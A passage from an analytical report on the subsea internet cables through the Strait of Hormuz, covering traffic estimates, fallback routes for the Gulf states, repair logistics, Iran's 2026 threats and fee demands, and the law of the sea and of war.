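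FALCON's landings are better evidence, because a cable cannot come ashore in Iran without crossing Iranian waters. *FLAG Falcon Cable Awareness*, which the cable's owner, Global Cloud Xchange, published to help seafarers avoid it, shows landings in Iran, Oman and the Arab Gulf states. GBI also serves Iran, according to the Reuters report *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (Maccioni, 2026). Steptoe is therefore right about both cables, and Mauldin's March statement was too broad.

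The March statement may still be accurate for the main lines if the links to Iran are the only parts that cross the boundary. It is unclear how much traffic between the Arab states and the rest of the world uses the parts in Iranian waters. Dawn's *How IRGC's 'permit' threats may impact submarine cables in Hormuz?* nevertheless repeated the March statement after Iran's threats in May. Whether a cable is in Iranian waters matters because a ship would need Iran's permission to repair it there.

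### How much of the world's traffic passes through

TeleGeography estimates that the cables through the Strait of Hormuz accounted for less than 1% of international bandwidth, the capacity of links between countries, as of 2025. John Wrottesley, the ICPC's operations manager, cited the figure to The National and said some media reports were overstating the strait's importance to the global internet, though he considered concern about the region itself valid.

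In October, Mauldin gave Reuters two figures for the Red Sea, which The Straits Times published: about 3% of global international demand and around 10% of traffic between regions. The second percentage is higher because it leaves out traffic between neighbours such as France and Germany. If both figures describe the same Red Sea traffic, they imply that traffic between regions is about 30% of all international traffic:

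3% ÷ 10% = 30%

Most of the larger figures also describe the Red Sea. Steptoe says 17% of global data traffic passes through the Bab el-Mandeb, and Al Majalla's *US-Iran war threatens the world's digital arteries* gives 17% to 20% for the Red Sea. Neither names a source. Both figures are also hard to reconcile with TeleGeography's, which put the Red Sea's share of international demand at 3%. Global traffic includes traffic that stays within one country, so the Red Sea's share of it should be smaller than 3%.

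The 30% figure for Gulf traffic seems to have originally described the Red Sea. In the Italian magazine article *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, Cochrane (2026) wrote that about 30% of global traffic uses the route through Egypt and the Red Sea, but the magazine's summary put a third of the world's online traffic in the Persian Gulf.

IntelliNews' opinion piece *Could Iran target undersea cables?* (2026) had made a similar claim in March, that 17 cables on the floor of the Gulf carry 30% of global internet traffic. It cited no source for either number. The author may have confused the Gulf with the Red Sea, since Capacity's *Iran-US war puts subsea cable network on a knife-edge* (2026) had given 17 as the number of Red Sea cables three weeks earlier. The IntelliNews piece also says the Gulf's cables lie 3,000 metres down, but the Gulf is nowhere much deeper than 100 metres.

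| Figure | Place | What it is a share of | Named source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% | Strait of Hormuz | International bandwidth, 2025 | TeleGeography |
| About 3% | Red Sea | Global international demand | TeleGeography |
| About 10% | Red Sea | Traffic between regions | TeleGeography |
| 17% to 20% | Red Sea | "Global" traffic, undefined | None |
| About 30% | Red Sea and Egypt, sometimes wrongly the Gulf | "Global" traffic, undefined | None |

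All the traceable figures come from TeleGeography, which sells the underlying data, so outsiders cannot easily check them. They are still much better than figures with no known origin.

However, a global share is a poor measure of how much a country depends on the strait. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar together have about 10 million people, roughly 0.1% of the world's population, so they could lose most of their international capacity without much effect on the world total.

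### What each country could fall back on

None of the five countries below relies entirely on subsea cables, according to Mauldin, although their land links may not have the capacity for all the traffic. Steptoe's warning that damage in the strait would "effectively cut off" some Gulf countries from the internet is therefore probably too strong.

Bahrain's subsea cables all land inside the Gulf, and it also has land connections to Saudi Arabia. If it lost the cables that pass through the strait, nearly all its traffic would have to go through Saudi Arabia.

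Qatar is in much the same position. All four cables in the table serve it, but each leaves the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, and Qatar's land link also runs to Saudi Arabia.

Kuwait can send traffic overland to both Saudi Arabia and Iraq. When the FALCON cable broke in the Red Sea in September 2025, the regulator said technicians had moved traffic to another cable by 8 pm the same day, with no disruption recorded inside the country, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait spared from regional internet outage* (2025). Losing every cable through the strait would be a much harder problem than losing one.

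The Iraqi route has its own risks. In April 2026 someone cut the main fibre supply on five routes at once in Basra, the Iraqi province next to Kuwait. Earthlink, Iraq's largest internet provider, lost service to all its customers in the city and blamed "outlaw groups", according to Shafaq News' *Internet outage hits Basra after sabotage of fiber network* (2026). It is unclear whether traffic from Kuwait used any of those cables.

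The UAE is much safer because most of its subsea cables land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman. A repair ship could reach those cables without passing through the strait, but the UAE would need enough capacity between Fujairah and its cities on the Gulf coast. The country also has land connections to its neighbours.

Saudi Arabia has only a few cable landings on the Gulf and gets the vast majority of its international bandwidth through the Red Sea. Losing the cables in the strait would therefore do little direct damage to its own service, but traffic from Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar would move onto its network all at once. Much of that traffic would then continue to Europe through the Red Sea, where cables broke in 2024 and 2025. The fallback routes for all three countries would partly depend on the Saudi network and the Red Sea cables.

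Countries further away are at less risk. The cables between Europe and Asia come no closer to the strait than about 900 miles (1,450 km), according to Mauldin, who sees little risk to that traffic from fighting there. India and East Africa also have many cables that never enter the Gulf. The Habtoor researcher told CNN that an attack could affect a large proportion of India's internet traffic and cause blackouts in parts of East Africa. That outcome would be more plausible if the Red Sea cables failed at the same time.

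Satellites could keep some essential users online but could not replace the cables. Steptoe compares the capacity of a single 2Africa fibre pair, 21 Tbps, to that of about one million low-orbit satellite connections, or 21 Mbps each, the speed of a modest household connection. Mauldin and Masha Kotkin, a geopolitical analyst, told Reuters that satellites were not a workable substitute on a national scale.

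### An invented example

Suppose a small Gulf country uses 4 Tbps of international capacity at its evening peak, sending 3 Tbps through the strait and 1 Tbps over a land link that can carry at most 2 Tbps. Then all its cables through the strait fail.

4 Tbps of demand − 2 Tbps of capacity = 2 Tbps with no route

Operators can reduce demand by storing more of the popular films and software updates on servers inside the country, which saves 0.8 Tbps, and by asking companies to postpone 0.2 Tbps of backups until night. That leaves 3 Tbps of demand, a third of which still exceeds the available capacity.

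The shortage would slow the country's internet at busy times rather than cut off a third of its websites. When a link is full, network equipment first holds data in a queue and then discards what it cannot hold. The sending computers detect the losses and send data more slowly. Films drop to a lower resolution, large downloads take longer and video calls break up. Operators can reserve capacity for hospitals and banks, but that leaves less for everyone else. At four in the morning, when demand falls to 1.4 Tbps, everything works normally.

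If a neighbouring country also loses its cables and takes 0.5 Tbps of the same land link, the first country has 1.5 Tbps left, which is half of its 3 Tbps evening demand. Engineers could add capacity by installing better equipment on the land link or lighting unused fibres in it, but they would need parts, time and agreements with the network on the other side of the border.

### How a repair works

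When a cable fails, equipment at the landing stations raises an alarm, and operators move traffic to other links. Engineers then locate the fault, for example by sending a pulse of light down the fibre and timing its reflection. If the reflection returns after one millisecond, the light has travelled 200 km there and back, so the fault is 100 km away. On long cables the repeaters complicate the measurement, so engineers combine it with other tests.

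The owner then calls in a repair company, usually one it already pays to keep ships on standby. The crew can load spare cable that matches the damaged type while the company applies for permits, but the ship cannot start work without the permits.

At the site, the crew finds the cable with a remotely operated vehicle, an underwater robot controlled from the ship. They cut out the damaged part, bring the ends on board and splice in a new length, joining each hair-thin fibre separately and then rebuilding the protective layers around the joint. After testing the line, the crew lowers it to the seabed and, in shallow water, usually buries it again. The ship has to hold its position for days during the repair.

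Repair work is usually a small part of an outage. FALCON was out of service off Egypt for 35 days in 2020, but e-Marine spent only five of them repairing its two faults, according to Offshore Energy's *GCX Repairs Red Sea Links*. Procedures can also change during a repair. When Covid-19 lockdowns began during a FALCON repair off the UAE, e-Marine and the cable's owner had to adapt to new government rules, according to Capacity's *GCX and E-Marine complete Falcon cable repairs*.

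### One ship inside the Gulf

Scientific American reported that about 60 ships worldwide lay and maintain subsea cables, and fewer than 20 of them do only repairs. The fleet deals with 150 to 200 faults a year. Fishing gear and anchors cause 70% to 80% of these, and Steptoe, citing the ICPC, attributes only about 1% to deliberate damage.

Repair ships and repair work are spread unevenly across regions. Mike Constable, a consultant who co-wrote a TeleGeography study of the fleet, said that a couple of repair ships in the Pacific do just two repairs a year, while other regions have much heavier demand. By 2040, nearly two-thirds of the maintenance ships will be near the end of their service lives. Companies now invest $4 billion to $5 billion a year in the cable industry but, according to Constable, almost nothing in ships to maintain the cables.

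Four of e-Marine's five ships were in the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean in March, and Mauldin told CNN in May that the Gulf still had only one. The ceasefire later gave ships a chance to enter or leave, and it is unclear how many were in the Gulf by December.

If several cables break at once, the number of ships limits repairs more than the other obstacles do. Operators can spread traffic over many links, and the Arab Gulf states have strong reason to grant permits because they want their cables working. But a ship can repair only one cable at a time. If four cables break and each repair takes ten days, including the journey, one ship finishes on days 10, 20, 30 and 40, an average wait of 25 days. With two ships, the average is 15 days and the last cable returns on day 20. e-Marine could send a second ship if the breaks were outside the Gulf, but to reach breaks inside it, that ship would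 have to come through the strait.

The Ile de Batz, the ASN ship stranded near Dammam in March, might have provided a second crew able to join cable. But it is a cable-laying ship, ASN had stopped work for safety reasons, and the ship may have left since then.

Windward later revised its May claim that ASN had paused repairs in the Gulf, which makes the claim look even weaker. The new version, *Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs Pause as Iran Demands ‘Protection Fees’*, dropped ASN's name from the headline and referred only to "major cable-laying operators". E-Marine does not appear to have announced a pause.

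### Damage since the war began

No cable is known to have broken in the strait itself between February and early December 2026. Reuters reported in late April that the war had not yet damaged any subsea cables, and Cochrane wrote a month later that none had been damaged in the strait. Operators do not always publicise faults, so a short outage could have gone unreported.

The one known fault elsewhere in the Gulf is on FALCON's subsea link between Al-Faw, in Iraq, and Kuwait. The link has been down since 28 October, according to *Selfserve Portal* (2026), FLAG's customer website. FLAG plans to send a ship, so the damage is probably in the cable and not in equipment on shore. The link is at the northern end of the Gulf, hundreds of kilometres from the strait.

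FLAG has not given a cause. Anchors and fishing gear cause most cable faults, so one of them is the most likely explanation. A Guards official had threatened Gulf cables a week earlier, so sabotage is worth considering, but nobody appears to have claimed responsibility or accused Iran.

On 5 December the cable was still waiting for repair, and the link had been down for 38 days. FLAG expected an Iraqi permit by 15 December and planned to start mobilising a ship that day, if one was available. The outage would reach 48 days before the ship set out. The permit is holding up this repair, at least for now, so the shortage of ships is not the main constraint when only one cable needs fixing.

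The effects are probably modest, since both countries have connections besides FALCON. But the link could also have served as a fallback. Iraq's state telecoms company had agreed to let Global Cloud Xchange send international traffic from FALCON across Iraq, according to 964media's *Iraq inks agreement for internet capacity via undersea cables*. While the link is down, Kuwait has one fewer way to reach that route.

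The length of the outage alone is not evidence that the war was responsible. Another FLAG link, between Mumbai, India, and Penang, Malaysia, failed on 28 January, a month before the first strikes on Iran. More than ten months later, the company still had no repair date and was consulting the authorities about next steps.

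## Iran's threats to the cables and its demand for fees

The first known Iranian statement about the Gulf's cables dates from late April 2026, about six weeks after Bloomberg reported that work on Pearls had stopped. The threats therefore did not cause the stoppage, but they may influence whether owners and insurers let a cable ship return. Iran began by demanding money, and by October its officials were talking openly about destroying cables.

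### The demand for fees

On 22 April, the day after Trump extended the ceasefire, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a report mapping the Gulf's subsea cables and data centres. Tasnim has close ties to the Revolutionary Guards but does not officially speak for them. Tasnim argued that the Arab side of the Gulf depended far more on subsea cables than Iran did. Iran International's *IRGC-linked media hints at threat to Persian Gulf undersea internet cables* (2026) described the report as a thinly veiled warning. The London-based broadcaster opposes the Iranian government, but its reading is plausible because Iran had hit Amazon's data centres weeks earlier.

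In early May, Tasnim and Fars, another agency linked to the Guards, claimed that the cables lay in Iran's sovereign territory. Tasnim proposed that the Guards charge foreign companies for an initial licence and annual renewals, according to Steptoe. It also wanted large technology companies to operate under Iranian law, and Iranian firms to have exclusive control over maintenance and repairs. The companies it meant included Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Salem and Tamimi reported for CNN.

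The idea gained official support on 9 May, when Ebrahim Zolfaghari, the spokesman for Iran's military, wrote on X, "We will impose fees on internet cables." A military spokesman does not set charges for foreign companies, though he can announce what the armed forces intend to enforce. News reports of his post mention no rate, starting date or collecting agency. Lawmakers in Tehran discussed a plan for the cables at about the same time.

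Windward claimed that this announcement led ASN to pause all its repairs in the region, but this is unconfirmed. ASN had not replied to The National's inquiry about it.

The maintenance proposal could do more harm than the fees. A company might treat a fee as a running cost, but if only Iranian firms could repair its cable, it would need Iran's cooperation after every fault. American sanctions would probably prevent many owners from hiring those firms. Repairs could then stall for months, as they did off Yemen.

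### Whether anyone has paid

There is no sign that Iran has ever set a fee for a cable or that any company has paid one.

The charges Iran's parliament worked on in the strait were for ships. In August it was reviewing a preliminary bill with navigation fees, compensation requirements and limits on hostile vessels, according to *Iran parliament weighs bill to regulate transit through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's English-language state broadcaster. On 23 August a parliamentary committee approved a provision to charge ships for services such as navigation, insurance and environmental protection, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Iranian MPs advance plan to charge Hormuz ships* reported. A month later the committee added penalties for ships that broke the rules, according to Press TV's *Iran parliamentary commission approves penalties for violators of Hormuz laws* (2026). None of these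 reports mentions cables, and parliament does not appear to have passed the bill.

Collecting a cable fee would also be difficult. US sanctions bar the big American technology companies from paying Iran, and Tasnim wanted the money to go to the Guards, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. Most of the cables run through Omani waters, where Iran has no authority to license them. Iran can turn back a ship that refuses to pay, but its main way to punish a cable owner would be to damage the cable or obstruct its repair, so the demand for fees always carried an implied threat.

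### From fees to sabotage

The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-August that the Guards had developed plans for further escalation that included sabotaging cables. The Jerusalem Post cited that report on 3 September in *IRGC should sever international fiber-optic cables, Iran media demands*, an article about growing pressure from Iranian hardliners. Hossein Shariatmadari, managing editor of the ultra-conservative newspaper Kayhan, had called for Iran to disrupt the cables or even cut them. He conceded that this would violate international law and hurt countries that had taken no part in the war, but argued that their failure to stand up to the United States made it acceptable. Shariatmadari commands no forces, but his views carry weight among hardliners because Iran's late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, appointed him.

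The same article reports a more serious claim by an unnamed American source, who told the Saudi broadcaster Al Arabiya that US strikes on the night of 1 September were a pre-emptive response to Iranian attacks on subsea cables. The claim is doubtful. A strike cannot pre-empt an attack that has already happened, so the source may have meant planned attacks. No cable is known to have broken in the strait this year, and nobody else seems to have confirmed the account.

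The most senior Iranian to discuss the cables was more cautious. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's defence and foreign policy, told Press TV in early October that another war could lead to strikes on US-linked digital infrastructure. He mentioned seabed cables, data centres and AI facilities, but said Iran had not added them to its targets, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Cites Hormuz Cables, Pledges New Targets* (2026).

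On 19 October the Guards' spokesman, Hossein Mohebbi, said that seven major cables ran beneath the strait. Accounts differ on whether he called them targets. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack undersea cables in the Strait of Hormuz*, which cites The Telegraph, quotes him as calling them "legitimate new targets". EconoTimes, relying on Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, wrote that he had not explicitly done so. The version from Fars, quoted for Russian state media in Karymova's (2026) *КСИР назвал возможными целями Ирана подводные кабели в Ормузском проливе*, supports Anadolu. In it, Mohebbi promised new weapons and new targets in the next phase of the war, then mentioned the seven cables and added that he was reminding the enemy of them, which was an obvious threat but not an explicit one.

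Two days later Yadollah Javani, a brigadier general and deputy for political affairs to the Guards' commander, made the threat much less ambiguous. He said that the United States and its allies had a great deal of capital in the region, and that Iran could "easily" destroy the cables under the strait if they attacked Iranian infrastructure. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* reported that he was speaking to Al-Alam, Iran's Arabic-language channel, so he was probably addressing the Gulf states at least as much as Washington. His job is political messaging, and he would not normally decide what the Guards attack.

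Neither general identified the seven cables, but 2Africa may be among them. According to CircleID's *Iran Escalates Threats Against Gulf Undersea Internet Cables*, Windward wrongly included 2Africa in its count of six cables in operation. If the Guards used a similar list, they were threatening a cable that does not yet carry traffic through the strait.

### The officials who spoke to Reuters

On 23 October two senior Iranian security officials told Reuters that Tehran had drawn up detailed plans to target Gulf cables if the United States and Israel attacked again. One said Iran would try to prevent repairs to prolong the disruption. "If Iran is attacked, there will be no more red lines," an official said. The other said Gulf states should blame Washington for any damage, according to The Straits Times.

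This is the strongest evidence of an actual plan, but the officials spoke anonymously and gave few details, so outsiders cannot judge how advanced the plans are. Iran's foreign ministry did not respond to a request for comment. The officials may also have wanted the story published, since a plan to cut cables can deter an attack only if the other side knows about it.

The stated condition had also changed. Javani had tied his threat to an attack on Iran's infrastructure, which might mean power stations or oil terminals, while the officials referred to any renewed attack on Iran. They may have meant the same thing, or Tehran may have wanted to leave the threshold unclear.

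The state broadcaster Press TV then made the threat sound more certain. It titled its 24 October explainer *Iran will target fiber optic cables if attacked* (2026), using "will" where Javani had used "could". The introduction described the cables as part of Iran's "leverage" beyond the strait itself.

### The AI-generated video

On 27 October, accounts linked to the Iranian government spread an AI-generated video on X. It depicts Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordering an attack on subsea cables, followed by a stock market crash, panic in an Amazon office and a failed payment at a McDonald's. Mok (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Cut Undersea Internet Cables*, quotes these details from the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), an American organisation that monitors media in the region. The account "Boom Boom" posted the video first, and "Iran Military Media" shared it with a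 joke about having no internet access.

CircleID noted that nobody had independently established who made or authorised the video. It is therefore propaganda rather than a government statement, and it offers no evidence about Iran's plans. It also exaggerates the likely effects, because its scenes seem to be set in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have more ways around the strait than the other Arab states inside the Gulf. Bahrain, Kuwait or Qatar would have been a more realistic setting.

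### November and December

On 6 November the Financial Times reported that at least four vessels linked to Iran had moved suspiciously near subsea cables, according to Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026). Three were oil tankers under US sanctions. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the fourth was a small Iranian fishing boat that lingered near the Europe India Gateway and Transworld cables in the Gulf of Oman from 21 to 26 October. It arrived there on the day Javani made his threat.

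Windward, which tracked the ships, believed they might have been mapping the cables or preparing to damage them. It pointed out that the ships had travelled normally until they reached the cables, unlike other ships waiting nearby for oil. But their behaviour could have been unrelated to the cables. Fishing boats linger to fish, and sanctioned tankers often switch off their tracking signals to hide where they load and unload oil. Four ships are also a small sample of the many that cross these cables. The two cables there do not appear to have been damaged afterwards.

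If Windward is right, the risk extends beyond the strait to the landings on the Gulf of Oman, including 2Africa's at Kalba and Barka. The October threats mentioned only the strait and the Persian Gulf.

Iran does not appear to have made any new official threat to the cables in late November or early December, even though it was attacking more ships. The fault on FALCON between Iraq and Kuwait began the day after the video appeared, but there is no evidence that the two are connected.

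### What the law of the sea allows

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state different powers in different waters. The state has sovereignty over the seabed within its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. Article 79 confirms that the state can set conditions for cables entering its territorial sea. The article does not mention fees, but states commonly charge for permits.

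The continental shelf, further out, is the seabed where a coastal state controls oil, gas and other natural resources. All states may lay cables there. The coastal state may take reasonable measures to explore for and extract its resources, but may not otherwise obstruct the laying or maintenance of cables. It has a say over the route of a pipeline, but not of an ordinary telecoms cable.

| Where the cable lies | What Iran can require |
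|---|---|
| In Iran's territorial sea | A permit and conditions, probably including a fee, for a new cable; for an existing one, whatever the original agreement allows |
| On Iran's continental shelf, further out | No general permit or fee; only reasonable measures connected with its natural resources |
| In Omani waters | Nothing; Oman sets the conditions |

Irini Papanicolopulu, a professor of international law at SOAS University of London, told CNN that Iran had to respect the contracts made when existing cables were laid, but that it could decide whether to admit new ones to its territorial sea and on what terms. The distinction matters most for FALCON and GBI, the two cables that cross Iranian waters. They also land in Iran, so their owners presumably already have agreements with Iranian authorities or companies. Iran could demand more money when those agreements expire, but the convention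 gives it no clear right to rewrite them now.

Pearls does not land in Iran. Its exact route through the Gulf is not public, but Iran could charge for it only if it entered Iran's territorial sea, not if it only crossed Iran's continental shelf. Tasnim's proposal to charge for the Gulf's cables in general therefore goes far beyond what the convention allows.

Iran signed the convention in 1982 but never ratified it, so the treaty itself does not bind Iran. The United States has not ratified it either. Many of the convention's rules still bind all states as customary international law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Salem and Tamimi write that lawyers regard the convention as binding in this way. That is broadly true of the rules on cables, but Iran disputes whether some other parts, especially the right of ships to pass through straits,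 apply to states outside the treaty. Iranian media cited the convention to support the fees, so it is awkward for Tehran to reject the limits in the same article.

They also cited Egypt, which earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from cables between Europe and Asia. CNN objected that the Suez Canal is artificial, while Hormuz is a natural strait under different rules. That difference matters more for ships than for cables, because the right of passage through a strait covers ships and aircraft but not cables. The stronger objection for cables is that their owners pay Egypt for landing stations and land routes, which Iran does not provide. Cables come ashore in Egypt and cross it by land to reach the Mediterranean, but most of the cables in Hormuz use no Iranian territory.

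### What the law of war says

The rules for wartime are older and less complete. An 1884 convention made it an offence to break a submarine cable deliberately, but it expressly left warring states free to act as they saw fit. Britain cut Germany's telegraph cables at the start of the First World War. In 1923 an arbitration tribunal refused to compensate a British company whose cable the United States had cut at Manila during the Spanish-American War in 1898.

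The Hague Regulations of 1907 protect cables that connect occupied territory with a neutral country, unless destroying them is absolutely necessary. Iran is not occupying any of the Arab Gulf states, so this rule gives cables in the Gulf little protection. The more relevant San Remo Manual, which legal and naval experts wrote in 1994, advises warring states to avoid damaging cables that do not exclusively serve one of them. The manual is influential, but it is not a treaty.

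Under the general rules on targets, which also apply, an attacker may strike only military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. A cable that carries communications for a US base might qualify, even though banks, hospitals and households also use it. Cutting several cables and prolonging the outage to pressure governments would be much harder to justify. Ships that repair civilian cables are normally civilian too, so Iran could not lawfully attack one simply to keep a cable out of service.

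Most of the cables also lie in Omani waters. If Oman counts as neutral, the law forbids either side from committing hostile acts there. That is an important difference from the Manila case, in which the United States cut the cable in enemy waters.

### Deterrence, a real plan or posturing

Alex Vatanka, who directs the Iran programme at the Middle East Institute in Washington, believes the threats are meant to deter another war. He told Reuters that Tehran wanted Gulf governments and company executives to press Trump over the risks to their investments. Dina Esfandiary of Bloomberg Economics similarly told CNN in May that Tehran wanted to impose such a high cost on the world economy that nobody would dare attack Iran again.

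The October statements fit this view well. Officials made them publicly and attached conditions, and Rezaei said the cables were not yet targets, which left room to bargain. A government that only wanted to destroy the cables would have little reason to give their owners months of warning.

But a threat meant to deter can also be a real plan, because threats work best when the country making them can carry them out. Iran had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz before it did so in March, and it has already struck data centres. Its ability to damage cables is less certain. Mostafa Ahmed, the Habtoor researcher, considers the Guards a real danger to them, but analysts disagree about what Iran can do, according to *تهدید کابل‌های اینترنت؛ ایران چگونه هزینهٔ جنگ را بالا می‌برد؟*, published by the US-funded Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda.

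The fee demand looks much more like posturing. Iran has not published a price, and the companies it named cannot legally pay. CNN suggested that the companies might also see it as posturing. The demand may still have helped Tehran claim authority over the strait.

Oil also gives Iran a stronger lever than the cables do. Fars estimated that a few days' disruption to the cables would cause tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. According to the US Energy Information Administration, about 21.2 million barrels of oil and petroleum products passed through the strait each day in 2025. At a round $80 a barrel:

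21.2 million barrels × $80 = about $1.7 billion a day

The gap between the two figures is large, although they measure different things, since delayed oil is not lost. Lynette Nusbacher, a military historian and former British Army intelligence officer, told The Jerusalem Post that Iran had not needed to use the cables because it could already put pressure on the world through the strait. That ability may be weakening, which would give Iran more reason to look for other means of pressure. Oil shipments had largely recovered by October, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believed US attacks had seriously weakened Iran's control of the waterway.

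Iran therefore seems to be using the cables mainly for deterrence, but it has probably made some real preparations. It may well leave them alone in a limited conflict, as it did, as far as anyone knows, after the American strikes in July and September. A campaign against Iran's power stations or oil industry would be a more serious test of that restraint. Nusbacher also thinks Iran could damage a less important cable as a warning, or do it in a way that let it deny responsibility.

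### What Iran itself could lose

Mike Constable, the consultant who studied the repair fleet, told Scientific American that an attempt to disrupt Kuwait, Qatar or Saudi Arabia could also damage cables that serve Iran, because the cables lie so close together. Iran is connected to FALCON and GBI, and it has a link to Oman through OMRAN/EPEG, another system on Windward's list.

That risk would probably not stop Iran in a major war. Iran has land connections to its neighbours, and its government has cut off most of the country's internet access for long periods. Steptoe sees this as evidence that Iran can tolerate going without connectivity. Iran's Houthi allies might have more to lose from an attack on cables in the Red Sea, because they earn money from cable landings in Yemen. Iran has not publicly threatened those cables, although damage to them would disrupt far more international traffic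 than damage to cables in the Gulf.

Constable considers landing stations on the coast more vulnerable than the cables themselves, and Iran could attack one without putting its own links at risk. Repairs to a break at sea have to wait for a cable ship, whereas technicians could reach a damaged station by road, though they might wait months for specialised equipment. Damage to a station that serves several cables could interrupt all of them at once. Countries with landing stations in different places would cope better than those with only one or two.

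The threat to prevent repairs may matter most to the owners of Pearls. A ship finishing the Gulf section would be at least as exposed as a repair ship, and Iran might treat both the same way. In June, WIOCC's Ryan Sher wanted concrete security guarantees before cable laying resumed. Since October, a promise of protection from the United States or the Gulf states would probably not be enough without some assurance from Iran that it would not interfere with cable ships.

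## Routes that avoid the Gulf and the Red Sea

The cables through the Strait of Hormuz carry the Gulf's traffic towards both Asia and Europe, and no single land route replaces them in both directions. Fibre through Iraq and Turkey leads only to Europe. Traffic for India or Singapore still has to cross the UAE or Oman to reach a landing station outside the strait.

Most of the alternatives avoid one of the two seas but still depend on the other. Fibre across Saudi Arabia bypasses Hormuz but usually ends at the Red Sea, and routes through Iraq often begin with a subsea cable in the Persian Gulf. Meta's Project Waterworth, a planned intercontinental cable, would avoid both seas but would not serve the Gulf.

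### Saudi Arabia

The most direct crossing runs from the Gulf coast to Jeddah, the route SeaMeWe-6 was planning to use. The obvious supplier is stc. The available capacity and price are not public, but Beck expected the price to be very high.

From Jeddah, traffic for Europe still needs a cable up the northern Red Sea and a path across Egypt. Cochrane writes that Telecom Egypt has a monopoly on that path and charges more than the market rate. The customer therefore pays for two costly land crossings and still depends on the northern Red Sea, though not on the waters off Yemen.

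One plan to avoid Egypt, the Trans Europe Asia System, would have crossed Saudi Arabia and continued to Israel. It depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. Cochrane thinks this is increasingly unlikely and reports that Saudi Arabia has turned to a route through Syria instead.

Relying on Saudi Arabia is also a political risk, above all for Qatar, which has no other land neighbour. Saudi Arabia closed their shared border from 2017 to 2021. The dispute gave Qatar a good reason not to send all its traffic through one country, even though closing a border does not itself cut fibre-optic cables. The dispute may also help explain why two Qatari companies have been so active in Iraq.

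### Oman and the UAE

Oman matters most for traffic to Asia. The recent fibre link from Dubai to Barka and Salalah already gives the UAE a route through Oman, though little about its capacity or price is public. Salalah is roughly 1,000 km from the Strait of Hormuz, while Fujairah, where most of the UAE's cables land, is only about 150 km away. The extra distance is useful because ships linked to Iran lingered near cables in the Gulf of Oman in October.

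Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait can reach Oman by land only through Saudi Arabia. Salalah is about 1,500 km from Kuwait City even in a straight line.

Fibre could also run directly from Oman into Saudi Arabia, since the two countries share a border in the Empty Quarter desert. Beck once expected SeaMeWe-6 to do this. If the fibre then continued north to the Mediterranean, it would connect Asia and Europe without touching the Gulf or the Red Sea. No cable owner appears to have announced a contract for such a route since the war began.

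### Iraq and Turkey

The corridor through Iraq to Turkey seems to have attracted more signed agreements since February than any other. It begins at Al-Faw, on Iraq's coast, or at the Kuwaiti border, and reaches Turkey about 950 km to the north-west. From there, other networks carry the traffic to Europe.

Gulf Bridge International (GBI), the Qatari company that owns one of the cables through Hormuz, is furthest ahead. In June, Iraq earned its first foreign currency from telecoms transit by leasing fibre to GBI, according to Telecompaper's *Iraq books first revenues from GBI international transit deal*. The lease is an indefeasible right of use, which lets a buyer use particular fibres, commonly for 15 to 20 years. Buyers often pay most of the price upfront.

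In November the Iraqi communications minister commissioned GBI's North Express Route through the country, according to Telecompaper's *Iraq commissions GBI's North Express Route*. The project had continued through at least one change of minister since it was announced in June. The route's capacity does not appear to be public.

GBI's subsea cable already lands in Iraq, so traffic from Doha on the North Express Route probably crosses the Gulf by subsea cable first. If so, the route avoids Hormuz but not the Gulf. If the cable broke between Doha and Al-Faw, GBI would need a repair ship already inside the Gulf, and perhaps an Iraqi permit like the one FALCON's owner was still waiting for in December.

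Ooredoo has taken longer and needed several agreements. Lee reported that it made its September transit deal with Iraq's General Company for Telecommunications and Informatics. This is probably the same state company as ITPC, 2Africa's landing partner at Al-Faw, under a different translation of its name. The October dark fibre agreement with iQ Networks covers the route towards Turkey, and a separate agreement with ITPC covers FIG's landing, according to Lee.

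None of these announcements includes a price, an opening date or a capacity for the land section. FIG's 720 Tbps is the capacity of the subsea cable, and Ooredoo may lease far less than that across Iraq. FIG is supposed to carry traffic from Doha to Iraq, but it will not open before late 2027. If the land section is ready first, Ooredoo will have to bring traffic to it through an older cable or overland through Saudi Arabia.

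In November, Iraq signed transit agreements with two more companies, the UAE's e& (under its old name, Etisalat) and Bahrain's Alliance Networks, according to Lee (2026) in *New Transit Deals to Route East-West Telecoms Cable through Iraq*. The Iraqi ministry's announcement included no terms. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain borders Iraq, so both companies also need a route to Iraq, as does WorldLink, the $700 million project from the UAE to Turkey.

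The four companies with transit agreements may not have four separate routes, because they may lease fibres in the same cables or along the same roads. The sabotage in Basra in April, when someone cut five routes at once, shows the risk of treating each contract as a backup.

Routes through Iraq are also exposed to Iran. Al-Faw faces Iranian territory across the Shatt al-Arab, the river that forms the border, and Iran has long supported armed groups inside Iraq. Both facts cast doubt on the security of what the ministry described as a "short and secure land corridor".

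### Syria

The Saudi plan would take traffic north through Syria and then under the Mediterranean to Greece. Saudi Arabia and Syria do not share a border, so the fibre would also have to cross Jordan or Iraq. Cochrane gives no owner, capacity, cost or opening date. An earlier land cable, JADI, named after Jeddah, Amman, Damascus and Istanbul, opened around 2010 and fell out of use during Syria's civil war.

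Syria's own connections are fragile. On 15 June 2026 the authorities announced damage to the subsea cable from Tartous to Alexandria, in Egypt, and called it an "act of sabotage". The cable is one of only four subsea cables serving the country, and officials identified no culprit, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria’s post-war tech risks* (2026). Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reported that the damage severely disrupted service across Syria and that the state operator warned a full recovery would take time.

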